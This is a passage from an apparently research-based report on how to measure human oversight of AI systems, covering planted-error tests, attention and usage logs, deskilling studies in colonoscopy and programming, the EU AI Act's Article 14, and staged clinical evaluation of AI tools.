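Showing how confident the AI is seems a more direct remedy, but its benefit is limited. *Evaluating the False Trust* cites a study in which confidence scores improved the calibration of people's trust but not the accuracy of their decisions, because people could not separate right from wrong answers with the same score. Suppose the AI is confident in 170 of the 260 disagreements and right in 140 of those, and unsure in the other 90 and right in 40. With this information alone, people do best by following the AI when it is confident and keeping their own answer when it isn't. They would then get 140 + 50 of the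 disagreements right, for a total of 910, which is only ten more than if they always followed the AI and far below the referee's 980. Real users may do worse. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions together with AI, the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether they switched to its answer.

Explanations that give people something to check look more promising. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, explanations that referred to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching by 12%. Raees and Papangelis also list positive results for second opinions and for cognitive forcing, which makes people think about a case before they can accept the advice. They list no effect for highlighted features, examples or displays of uncertainty. Some interventions only replace one error with another. According to *PaperTrail*, marking uncertain words or withholding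 the direct answer reduced over-reliance in one experiment, but often took more time and did not reliably improve appropriate reliance. A team that tests a new explanation or display should therefore report separately how often people follow right advice and how often they follow wrong advice, and treat it as a success only if the difference between the two rates grows.

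## Measuring attention and checking

If an AI system is right 99% of the time, a reviewer who approves everything it produces will also be right 99% of the time. Accuracy alone therefore can't show whether the reviewer is still checking the output. To find out, a team has to record what people do before they decide, or plant errors and see whether the reviewers catch them.

### How attention fails when the AI is usually right

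Attention can lapse because very little happens, as in the vigilance experiments that Bainbridge described. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) also cites aviation research linking cockpit automation to more mind-wandering.

People who still check for errors may miss them because they are rare. In a 2005 laboratory experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people searching images missed about 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but about 30% when only one image in a hundred did. People who seldom find anything tend to stop searching sooner and to want more evidence before they report a target. People may also dismiss alerts unread after too many false alarms, or stop opening a tool that slows them down.

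Checking less can be a reasonable response to a good tool. Dell'Acqua (2022), in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, describes this with a simple model of a recruiter who receives an AI's assessment of a candidate. A right decision is worth 1 to the recruiter, and checking the application costs *C*. The recruiter checks only if

C ≤ probability that the candidate is good, given the AI's signal ≤ 1 − C

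With *C* = 0.1, the recruiter checks a candidate who is 80% likely to be good given the AI's signal, but accepts a candidate with a 95% chance without checking. A more accurate AI leaves fewer candidates in the doubtful range, so the recruiter checks fewer applications.

The model assumes that checking always gives the right answer. Decisions are then perfect with a useless AI, because the recruiter checks everything, and with a perfect AI, because there is nothing to catch. Between these extremes, some errors get through. The model shows that a better AI could lead to worse decisions, but not how often this happens, because real recruiters make mistakes even when they check. It also suggests that making missed errors matter more to the person checking would help.

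### Planted errors

The most direct test of checking is to plant errors and count how many people catch. Suppose a hospital inserts 40 wrong doses into AI-written discharge summaries, and the doctors who review them catch 28. The catch rate is 70%. A standard 95% interval for a proportion, the Wilson interval, is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

With *p* = 0.70, *n* = 40 and *z* = 1.96, the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 55% to 82%. The hospital therefore can't tell whether its doctors catch just over half of such errors or more than four in five.

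Even this interval is too narrow if a few doctors did all the checking. If four doctors reviewed ten errors each and the intraclass correlation was 0.10, the design effect would be 1.9. The 40 errors would then carry about as much information as 21 independent ones, and the interval would widen to about 49% to 85%.

To interpret the catch rate, the hospital also needs two other measurements. The first is how many correct summaries doctors reject, because a doctor who rejects every summary catches all 40 errors. The second is how many of the same errors doctors would find or avoid without the AI. In the Nottingham experiment, readers caught few of the cancers that the software had missed. This suggested that the software had influenced them only because the same readers had found far more of those cancers unaided.

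The errors chosen for a test affect which users appear careless. In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow a wrong suggestion that put a mammogram in too high a category. Their average bias score on these cases was 4.0, compared with 2.4 for moderately experienced radiologists and 1.2 for very experienced ones. Across all wrong suggestions, however, the moderately experienced group rated only 24.8% of mammograms correctly, not much better than the inexperienced group.

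### Why the number of planted errors matters

If the hospital's AI makes a dosing error in 1% of summaries, collecting 40 natural errors would take about 4,000 summaries. A doctor who reviews 50 a day would need 80 working days, and someone else would have to check all 4,000 independently to find the errors. Planting errors in 20% of summaries produces 40 errors from 200 summaries.

But a doctor who encounters an error in every fifth summary is likely to be more suspicious and read more closely than one who encounters an error every other day. A test with many planted errors may therefore make readers more vigilant than usual and overstate the catch rate in normal work. In both mammography experiments, the suggestions were wrong on at least 30% of the test cases, so readers had plenty of opportunity to learn that the suggestions were unreliable. Many still followed them, and readers might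 have done worse if the errors had been rarer.

A team can randomly assign people to different error rates to estimate how the rate affects the share of errors they catch. Getting 40 errors takes 200 cases at an error rate of 20%, 800 at 5% and 2,000 at 2%. If people catch a smaller share as errors become rarer, the team should expect them to catch an even smaller share at 1%.

Airport security has a more extreme version of the same problem, since a screener may go a whole career without seeing a real bomb. Many airports use threat image projection, in which software inserts stored images of weapons or explosives into the X-ray images of real passengers' bags. When screeners spot a threat, they press a button, and the system shows whether it was a projection. The system also records hits and misses. Because the projections are spread over ordinary shifts, supervisors can build a record for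 each screener over months.

Projection permanently raises the rate at which screeners see threats, so supervisors measure the same vigilance that protects passengers. It doesn't measure how well screeners would do if threats appeared only at their real rate. If an airport switched the projections off after a good result, the vigilance it had measured would no longer match the vigilance protecting passengers. Airports also need to replace the images regularly, since screeners may learn to recognise old ones. A hospital could copy this arrangement, but it would need a reliable way to remove each planted dose before anyone acted on it.

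### Time, opened sources and gaze

Software can record how long people spend on each case and which sources they open. Dell'Acqua used both measures in an experiment with 181 professional recruiters. Each recruiter judged whether the candidates in 44 job applications had mathematical ability above a threshold. The applications came from an international survey of adult skills, so the right answers were known. Recruiters had to click a button to read a section of a CV, so the software could record which sections they opened.

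The experiment randomly assigned recruiters to work with no AI or with an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or always. Recruiters knew how accurate their AI was and practised with it first. Those with the 75% AI spent more time on each application and clicked more often than those with the 85% AI, though the difference in time was clearer. They also followed the AI's advice less often.

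The effect on decisions was less clear. Recruiters with the 75% AI scored higher on average than those with the 85% AI, but the difference was statistically significant only on a ten-point score that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence, not on the share of correct decisions. Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the advantage. Both groups did better on average than recruiters without AI, although popular accounts sometimes get this wrong. For example, Ethan Mollick writes in *Co-Intelligence*, in a passage quoted in *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024), that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with no AI.

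The experiment also shows why time and clicks are imperfect measures of checking. Recruiters spent less time on later applications, but their accuracy hardly changed, so they may have become more efficient. Recruiters with the perfect AI spent less time than those without AI but clicked about as often. A team that recorded only clicks would have concluded that the perfect AI made almost no difference to effort, and it could not have known whether recruiters read the documents they opened.

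People may take longer because the AI creates extra work. In the Nottingham experiment, according to AuntMinnie, the median reading time rose from 25 seconds for mammograms with no visible marks to 34 seconds for those with four or more. Readers may have used the extra nine seconds to examine the breast thoroughly or just to dismiss the marks. Time is more informative when a team compares the same cases with and without the AI, and separates cases where the AI was right from those where it was wrong.

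Eye tracking can help distinguish a person who never looked at an error from one who looked and dismissed it. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), the eye-tracking study that RSNA described, found that radiologists with AI support also spent less time on the rest of the breast, and interprets this as a more efficient search. That is reasonable when the AI has marked the right areas, but if a tumour lies elsewhere, radiologists have less time to find it. An eye-tracking study therefore needs enough cases where the AI is wrong. Eye tracking also can't show what a person is thinking, since someone can stare at a tumour while thinking about something else.

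### Alert responses and secondary tasks

The usual measure for alerts is the share that people dismiss, which is hard to interpret without knowing how many alerts were false. For example, the detector from the first section correctly marks 5 women with cancer and wrongly marks 50 women without it. A reader who dismisses exactly the 50 false marks has a dismissal rate of 91%. A reader who dismisses 50 marks at random has the same rate but will, on average, act on fewer than one of the five cancers. The team should report dismissals of true and false alerts separately.

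Response times are weak evidence of whether people read alerts. Someone who closes an alert within a second has probably not read it, although an experienced nurse may recognise a familiar one at a glance. A nurse may also close an alert because they are already at the bedside. Recording what happens next, such as whether the nurse examines the patient, is more useful.

Researchers can measure spare attention with a secondary task, such as pressing a key whenever a tone sounds. Slower responses suggest that the main task is taking up more of the person's attention. However, a person may respond quickly because the AI has made the work easier or because they have stopped checking its output. Slow responses may come from careful checking or from struggling with a confusing screen. Planted errors help researchers interpret the results, because a person who has attention to spare and still catches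 the errors is probably not neglecting the work. The tones are also distracting, so this method suits a simulation better than a working hospital.

### Use over a shift

A tool can also fail because people stop using it. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) reports on a four-week trial, published in *Nature Medicine*, of an AI system called SHAKED in a hospital emergency department. The trial followed 1,138 patients in two parallel units, only one of which had the system. Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, but doctors' use of the system fell from 68% to 30% over the trial.

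Use also declined within shifts. Each additional hour on shift lowered the odds that a doctor would open the system by 28%, with a 95% interval of 17% to 38%. If the decline is the same every hour,

odds after h hours = starting odds × 0.72ʰ

A doctor with a 60% chance of opening the system at the start of a shift would have about a 29% chance after four hours and a 10% chance after eight. A test in the first hour of each shift would greatly overestimate how much doctors use the system.

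Yesil attributes the decline to fatigue, but the odds alone can't establish that. Later hours may be busier, or doctors may already know what they need to about patients they have been treating for some time. Fatigue within a shift also wouldn't easily explain a decline over four weeks, which could be due to novelty wearing off. Doctors' odds of using the system were about three times as high for radiology consultations, so some of the decline may have come from learning where it was useful.

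Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units. Because doctors used the system so little, this result is weak evidence of what it could achieve with consistent use. Usage logs are still worth keeping because they are easy to collect and cover every shift, but they can't show whether a doctor who opened the system read its advice carefully.

### Measuring engagement and output together

An intervention may make people more engaged without improving their work, or improve the work while people pay less attention to it. Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) measured both engagement and work quality in *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, a randomised experiment at Microsoft Research. The 297 online participants each wrote two professional briefs with a chatbot. For the first brief, about half had a "scaffold", a set of on-screen controls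 that asked them to specify their goal and audience and then break the task into parts before the AI wrote a draft. Nobody had it for the second brief.

| Measure | With scaffold | Without scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Time on the first brief | 27.8 minutes | 16.4 minutes |
| Mental workload during the first brief, from 1 to 10 | 4.71 | 3.96 |
| Recalled the first brief's topic three days later | 64.6% | 45.6% |
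| Recalled the second brief's topic three days later | 54.4% | 38.0% |

The scaffold improved the quality of the first brief by about 0.09 points on a four-point scale, or 0.29 standard deviations. A smaller advantage of 0.07 points remained on the second. These scores came from a language model and agreed only moderately with human ratings, although human raters also favoured the scaffold group in a sample of 107 briefs. Time spent did not explain the difference in quality, which is another reason not to treat minutes as a measure of useful attention.

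Participants with the scaffold did better work but rated the AI as less helpful and felt less in control. Their extra workload came mainly from prompting and managing the AI and from keeping track of ideas. They did not find the topic significantly harder to understand and write about. A workload questionnaire alone could therefore have made the scaffold look like a failure.

The prompts are a more direct sign of disengagement. On the second brief, 119 of the 297 participants pasted at least half of the task reminder or the scenario description into their prompts, despite a bonus for the best briefs. The share was 36.6% among those who had used the scaffold and 43.8% among the others. Kewenig and colleagues see this as handing over even the job of specifying the work, though pasting the instructions may be a sensible way to start.

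The recall results are less certain. Only about half of the participants returned for the follow-up, and the estimated effect on the odds of recalling the first topic ranged from a 1.2-fold to a 21-fold increase. Naming the topic is also a very easy test of memory, and the scoring accepted the topics in either order. The drafts contained no planted errors, so it remains unknown whether people who think harder about their request also check the answer more carefully. Inserting a few false claims into the drafts would be a simple way to test this.

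### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people responsible must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, monitor it for anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. For some biometric identification systems, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions.

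EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone these duties. For stand-alone high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

Article 14 prescribes no test of attention, sets no minimum catch rate, and doesn't require planted errors or records of how long people spend checking. A provider could supply clear warnings, training material and a stop button without measuring whether the people overseeing the system notice mistakes. A hospital that wants to know whether its own staff notice them has to test those staff at an error rate close to the one they will face.

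## Measuring whether people keep their skills

A doctor who carefully reads every AI-written discharge summary will still miss wrong doses if they have forgotten the right ones. To find out whether people keep such knowledge, a team needs a withdrawal test, which measures what people can do without the AI after a period of using it.

### Designs for a withdrawal test

Suppose radiologists find 74% of cancers unaided before their hospital installs detection software, and 70% when they read without it six months later. The software may have caused the fall, but the later scans may also have been harder. If radiologists at a similar hospital without the software went from 74% to 73% over the same months, then

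effect of exposure = (70 − 74) − (73 − 74) = −3 points

This assumes that both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which is more plausible if the software was assigned at random.

| Design | What the team measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after | Unaided work before the AI arrives and after a period of use | Other things may have changed in the meantime |
| Three phases | Unaided work, work with the AI, then unaided work again | The same, although the middle phase shows whether people do better with the AI |
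| Alternating days | Unaided work on some days while people use the AI on others | Can't show whether a loss lasts once the AI is gone |
| Parallel group | The same unaided tests in people who never have the AI | The groups may differ, or the comparison group may use AI privately |
| Delayed retest | A second unaided test days or months after withdrawal | People practise in between, and some don't return |

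A team can combine these designs, for example by adding a parallel group and a delayed retest to a three-phase trial.

The right baseline depends on the type of loss. Deskilling means that people perform worse without AI than they did before they started using it, so a drop from their performance with AI is not enough to show it. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) cites a study in which AI gave non-technical consultants technical abilities that disappeared when they no longer had the tool. The study's researchers compared the AI to an "exoskeleton". Losing those abilities doesn't necessarily mean that the consultants lost any skill of their own.

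A learner has no earlier skill level from which to measure a decline, so a test for never-skilling needs a parallel group that learns without AI. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) also describes "mis-skilling", in which a learner acquires a flawed skill that looks like a real one. A test for mis-skilling has to include cases where the flawed method gives a wrong answer.

A passing loss of effort can look like a loss of skill. Someone who has just lost a helpful tool may be annoyed or unwilling to work through a long problem. A team could offer a random half of the participants a bonus for correct unaided answers, then retest everyone after a week of ordinary work without the AI. If the bonus restores performance, the problem was mostly effort. If the week of practice restores it, people were rusty and may only need regular sessions without the AI. If neither does, they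 probably need retraining.

The test also has to cover the skills most at risk. Margondai and colleagues cite aviation research in which automation left pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next. A test that covered only routine handling would have missed most of this decline.

A government ban can also remove people's access to an AI system. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) summarises a study of 36,000 users of the coding platform GitHub around the time Italy banned ChatGPT. Less experienced programmers worked faster and wrote better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones were slightly slower at routine tasks. This is useful evidence of how ChatGPT was affecting their work at the time, but it doesn't show whether they were better or worse programmers than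 before they first used it.

### Two colonoscopy studies

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for polyps, especially adenomas, which can turn into cancer. Detection software marks suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of procedures in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software in late 2021. The software switched on automatically on some days and was off on others. The study compared unaided procedures from the three months before the software was introduced with those from AI-free days in the three months after. Although the 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, their unaided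 adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648).

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-phase trial in Norway with 13 doctors and 5,013 procedures. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, so they don't come from rival research groups. The odds ratios in the table divide the odds of a finding in unaided work after exposure to AI by the odds before it, so a value below 1 means a decline.

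| | Poland | Norway, experienced | Norway, inexperienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 | 6 | 7 |
| Finding counted | An adenoma or cancer | A polyp of 5 mm or more | A polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Unaided, before AI | 28.4% | 28.3% | 31.9% |
| With AI | 25.3% | 26.7% | 39.5% |
| Unaided, after exposure | 22.4% | 27.2% | 36.3% |
| Odds ratio (95% interval) | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |
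| Time of the later unaided work | While AI was in use on other days | After AI had gone | After AI had gone |

The Polish study had no parallel group for comparison, and conditions at the centres changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which left the centres room for more patients from their waiting lists. The number of procedures rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, which includes those done with AI. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age group and sex, but the new patients may have differed in other ways. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review for the American College of Gastroenterology, Zhou (2025) also points out that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect what they find.

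The 25.3% detection rate with AI is the hardest result to explain by deskilling alone. If the software helps, doctors using it should have done better than before it arrived, but they did slightly worse, though that difference could be chance. Perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas, or the doctors had become less attentive whether or not they were using AI. Regression to the mean may also have contributed, since more ordinary months tend to follow unusually good ones, and the two centres with the highest initial rates fell furthest, by 8.4 and 12.1 points.

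The average number of adenomas found per procedure fell from 0.54 to 0.43, or about 20%, while the detection rate fell by 21%. Margondai and colleagues relay another criticism, that the fall in the average was not significant, which would be odd if doctors had really lost skill. This criticism is weak because the two measures fell by similar proportions. The number of advanced adenomas found per procedure stayed at about 0.06, so any loss of skill may have mainly affected detection of less dangerous growths, but doctors found only about 90 advanced adenomas in total, too few to be sure.

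### Why the Norwegian trial does not refute the Polish study

For experienced doctors, the two intervals overlap between 0.76 and 0.89, so a true odds ratio of 0.85, which would mean a fall from 28% to about 25%, fits both studies. Overlap is only a rough guide, but a direct comparison also leaves chance as a possible explanation for the difference. The Norwegian odds ratio is 1.35 times the Polish one, with an approximate 95% interval of 0.98 to 1.86, which narrowly includes 1. Still, the Polish estimate of 0.69 lies outside the Norwegian interval, which is evidence against a lasting loss of that size among the experienced Norwegian doctors.

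The studies also counted different things. The Norwegian doctors estimated the size of polyps by eye, and the trial did not count any below 5 mm. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that in an earlier trial with 685 patients, AI helped mainly with adenomas smaller than 10 mm, including those of 5 mm or less. If doctors get used to leaving the smallest growths to the software, the Norwegian trial would miss some of the skill they lose.

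Timing may matter even more, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian ones had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may fade once doctors stop using AI. The experienced doctors' final phase came about four months after their AI phase on average, which left them time to recover. These doctors also found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much.

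The inexperienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3% mostly because those with higher initial rates did a larger share of the procedures in the last phase, so the rise is weak evidence of lasting learning. The three doctors with the lowest initial rates did only 56 of the 476 procedures in that phase. If all seven doctors had kept their initial rates, the group's rate would still have risen to 35.8%. The last phase also came an average of 17 months after the first, and beginners normally improve over such a period, so ordinary learning could have hidden some deskilling. A parallel group of beginners working without AI would have revealed this.

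With the sample-size formula used earlier for two arms, detecting a fall from 28% to 22% takes

n = 7.84 × (0.2016 + 0.1716) / 0.0036 ≈ 813 procedures per period

before any allowance for clustering. The Polish study had 795 and 648. The experienced Norwegian group had enough, with 1,075 and 1,045, but the inexperienced group had only 678 and 476. Detecting a fall from 28% to 25% would take about 3,390 per period, far more than either study had.

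More procedures can't make up for too few doctors, because doctors may change by different amounts. Suppose their true changes have a standard deviation of 8 points. Even with unlimited procedures, the 95% margin of error for the average change would be

1.96 × 8 / √6 ≈ 6.4 points

with six doctors, and 3.6 points with 19. Getting it down to 2 points would take about 62 doctors. As described, both studies' statistical models allow for doctors who start at different levels but not for doctors who change by different amounts, so the published intervals may be too narrow.

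### Learners who start with AI

Trainees who use detection software might learn from its marks what to look for, or they might come to depend on the marks. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three doctors who had trained with AI with three who had trained without it. Each then did 1,000 colonoscopies without AI. The AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5% of procedures, compared with 30.3% for the others. They also seemed to spend about a minute longer inspecting the bowel, although more than a third of the inspection times were missing. The researchers suggest that frequent alerts during training had taught them to look more thoroughly.

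This is encouraging, but the study was retrospective and did not randomize who trained with AI. The published interval for the difference, 2.9 to 7.6 points, also appears to treat all 6,000 procedures as independent. With 1,000 procedures per doctor, even an intraclass correlation of 0.01 gives a design effect of about 11, which would widen the interval to about −2.5 to 13.1 points. The difference could therefore be explained by three doctors who were naturally better.

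Shen and Tamkin used a stronger design but studied a shorter period of learning. They randomly assigned 52 programmers to complete two tasks with or without an AI assistant that could write the complete solution on request. The tasks used Trio, a Python library that was new to the participants. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz on Trio without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, with the largest gap on questions about finding errors in code. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but this difference was not statistically significant.

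How people used the assistant may matter as much as whether they had it. Anthropic, the AI company where the research took place, reports that the 12 participants who relied on the assistant most heavily to write or fix their code averaged under 40%. Seven others asked only conceptual questions and averaged 65%, nearly as much as people without AI. But participants chose their own approach, so those who asked about concepts may already have been keener to learn.

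The programmers had no Trio skills to lose, so the study tested never-skilling, and only over the first half hour. The AI group had clearly learned less when quizzed minutes after the tasks, but a few weeks of working with Trio might have closed or widened the gap. A retest after a month on the job would help show which.

### Removing the AI without warning

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a few minutes with AI affect how well people work without it afterwards, and how readily they give up. In the first experiment, 354 people solved fraction problems online, some with a chatbot that already had the answers. After 12 problems the chatbot disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. The chatbot group solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and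 skipped 11%.

Much of that gap may come from a flaw in the design. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the chatbot could pass this test without knowing any fractions. After all exclusions, the AI group had lost 6 of 191 people and the control group 43 of 163, so the remaining control group was probably better at fractions. In a second experiment with 667 people, Liu and colleagues based exclusions on a test given before the chatbot was available. The gap shrank from 17 points to 6, with the AI group solving 71% and the control group 77%. The difference in skipping, 10% against 7%, was no longer significant.

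A third experiment, which gave 201 people reading questions, again found a larger gap, with the AI group solving 76% and the control group 89%. The AI group also skipped more questions. In all three experiments, the difference in skipping could account for at most about half of the difference in solved problems. The rest came from wrong answers, which may also reflect a lack of effort, since pay didn't depend on being right.

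People probably missed some practice, lost patience, or both, rather than forgetting fractions in a quarter of an hour. In the second experiment, people who said they had mainly asked the chatbot for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who said they had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, close to the control group. The two chatbot groups had similar scores at the start, but people chose how to use the chatbot, so other differences between the groups could explain the gap. Liu and colleagues did not retest anyone later, and they say they don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days. For now, the experiments are better evidence of a temporary loss of effort and practice than of deskilling.

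### When losing a skill matters

Calculators are the usual counter-example to worries about deskilling. Margondai and colleagues cite pooled analyses of 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which using calculators improved students' calculation and problem-solving skills. They suggest that generative AI might be different because a calculator leaves the student to work out what to calculate, while a chatbot can do that as well as the arithmetic. They treat this as a hypothesis with only early support.

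Some skills are also not worth keeping. An office may lose nothing if its staff forget how to do long division. Losing a skill matters if people sometimes have to work without the AI, or if they need the skill to check or guide the AI or to learn something else. Liu and colleagues argue that students need fractions to understand algebra, even though a machine can easily do the fractions for them.

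Programmers who can't find errors in code will struggle to supervise an AI that writes it. In colonoscopy, the software can only mark what the camera shows, so the doctor still has to expose the whole bowel wall. People also need their skills in case they lose the tool. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a 2018 study of accountants who lost an automated system, one without AI, after using it for more than a decade and found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

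Whether a loss outweighs the benefit depends partly on how often the AI is available. If it is available for a share *a* of cases,

net change = a × gain with AI − (1 − a) × loss without it

Zhou cites a pooled analysis of 44 trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of colonoscopies with AI and 36.7% without it, a gain of 8 percentage points. If unaided detection falls by 6 points, as it did in Poland, the AI has to be available for more than 43% of procedures to raise detection overall.

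But Budzyń and colleagues point out that exposure to AI may have lowered unaided performance in such trials too. If it lowered performance by 6 points, the true gain would be only 2 points, and the AI would have to be available for more than 75% of procedures to give a net benefit. Zhou replies that this depends on whether the doctors doing the unaided procedures in each trial had used AI before. Wang and Baiocchi raise the same question about randomising cases, and here the answer could change a hospital's decision.

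### Testing for long enough

Few evaluations last long enough to detect a lasting loss of skill. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (de Jong, 2026) reports that most studies of AI-assisted decisions take place in a single session. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis in which 83% of evaluations of AI agents measured technical correctness and only 5% looked at behaviour over time. Even in medicine, *Augmentation or erosion?* bases its assessment of lost skill on the Polish study alone, and treats the result as a reason for more research, not an established effect.

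Over a longer trial, people's skills also change for reasons other than AI. Pedersen and colleagues mention a three-year study in which unaided detection did not decline after AI was introduced, but note that ordinary learning over such a long period makes the result hard to interpret. A parallel group is therefore even more valuable in a long trial than in a short one.

De Jong adds that people can come to depend on prompts designed to keep them thinking, since some may learn to reflect only when prompted. A withdrawal test of a tool with such prompts should remove the prompts along with the AI.

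A hospital could monitor doctors' skills by having them do some procedures without AI. If 20 doctors each do 400 colonoscopies a year, one in ten of them without AI, the hospital gets 800 unaided procedures a year. That is nearly enough to detect a 6-point fall in the adenoma detection rate from one year to the next, before accounting for clustering. However, if the AI raises the detection rate by 8 points, about 64 of those 800 patients would have no adenoma found when the doctor would have found one with the AI. Recorded videos avoid that risk and let every doctor judge the same cases, but they test only whether doctors recognise a polyp on the screen, not whether they steer the camera well enough to bring it into view.

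## Running the evaluation in clinics

Hospitals usually test an AI system in stages to find most of its faults before it can affect many patients. The table lists the usual order, although many products skip a stage or go through two at once.

| Stage | What it can show | What it cannot show | A reason to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader study: clinicians judge stored cases with and without the AI | Whether they judge better with it, and who does worse | How they behave when a patient is waiting | The AI's errors cost more correct answers than its advice adds |
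| Silent running: the AI processes live data, but no one treating patients sees its output | Whether it works on this hospital's patients and records | What staff do with the output | It misses too many cases or would raise too many false alarms |
| Live pilot: a few clinicians use it in real care | Whether people use it, and what goes wrong | Whether patients do better | A serious harm, or staff who ignore it |
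| Randomised trial | Its average effect on patients or staff | Rare harms, and effects of later versions | An interim analysis that shows harm |
| Monitoring after adoption | Whether performance holds up over time | What would have happened without the AI | Performance below a limit set in advance |

### Reader studies

*Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) studied 140 radiologists on 15 chest X-ray tasks, using 324 patient cases. AI helped some radiologists and made others less accurate. Years of experience, specialty and familiarity with AI did not reliably predict who would benefit, and weaker radiologists did not consistently gain more than stronger ones. Wrong AI predictions lowered accuracy. Experience did give radiologists some protection in the planted-error experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. But that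 experiment measured how people respond to wrong advice, whereas Yu and colleagues measured the net effect of right and wrong advice.

A hospital therefore can't assume that an average gain applies to each of its radiologists. But it also needs a lot of data to tell which ones the AI harms. Suppose a radiologist finds 80% of tumours with or without the AI, and reads 50 scans with tumours in each condition. If the readings are independent, the standard error of the measured change is

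√(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 50) = 8 points

About one in six such radiologists would appear to lose 8 points or more by chance. A hospital should check whether the loss recurs on a second set of cases before it takes the AI away from anyone.

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) examined why radiologists gained so little from AI predictions. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight relative to their own judgement, and they treated it as independent evidence even though they and the AI had looked at the same image. The paper concluded that unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, it is usually better to give each case either to a radiologist or to the AI than to have them work together. The Swedish MASAI trial used a milder version of this idea when it assigned some examinations to one radiologist and others to two.

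### Silent running on live data

Stored cases are often cleaner than the data a hospital produces every day. In silent running, the team compares the AI's output on live records with what later happens to the patients. The team should test the complete system this way, not each component separately. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues cite a study in which AI agents that rarely made things up when run alone did so at rates approaching 14% when linked, because errors from one agent caused the next to do so.

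The Epic Sepsis Model, which warns staff about a life-threatening reaction to infection, shows what can happen without this stage. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, hundreds of US hospitals were using the model before anyone had evaluated it independently. Researchers then checked it against 38,455 hospital stays. It had a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 83%, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. These figures imply roughly the following for 1,000 stays:

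| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 22 | 159 |
| No alert | 44 | 775 |

A silent run of 1,000 stays would have included about 66 sepsis cases, enough to estimate sensitivity to within about 11 percentage points. A single hospital could therefore have found out that the model was missing more than half of its sepsis cases before switching the alerts on. Doctors who see alerts one patient at a time can't easily work this out.

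The team should also record whether an alert would have come before or after the doctor acted. A correct warning that arrives after the doctor has ordered antibiotics improves the accuracy score but doesn't help the patient. The team needs a plan for cases where the silent system detects a danger that the staff have missed, since withholding the warning to protect the study would be hard to defend.

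### What DECIDE-AI asks of a live pilot

DECIDE-AI, a guideline that Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues published in 2022, covers the first small studies in which an AI system influences real care. It has 17 AI-specific items and ten general ones. It sets out what researchers should report, but doesn't specify how large a study must be or what result is good enough.

Researchers should describe the patients and the clinicians, how the clinicians learned to use the system, which version they used, and where it fitted into their work. They should also report how often the clinicians used the system and agreed with it, what errors occurred, and any changes to the system during the study. Under DECIDE-AI, they should also evaluate usability and look for signs of a learning curve.

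A pilot is usually too small to show that a system is safe. If no serious harm occurs among *n* patients, the upper 95% confidence limit on the true rate is about 3/*n*. With 300 patients and no harm, the rate could still be as high as 1%.

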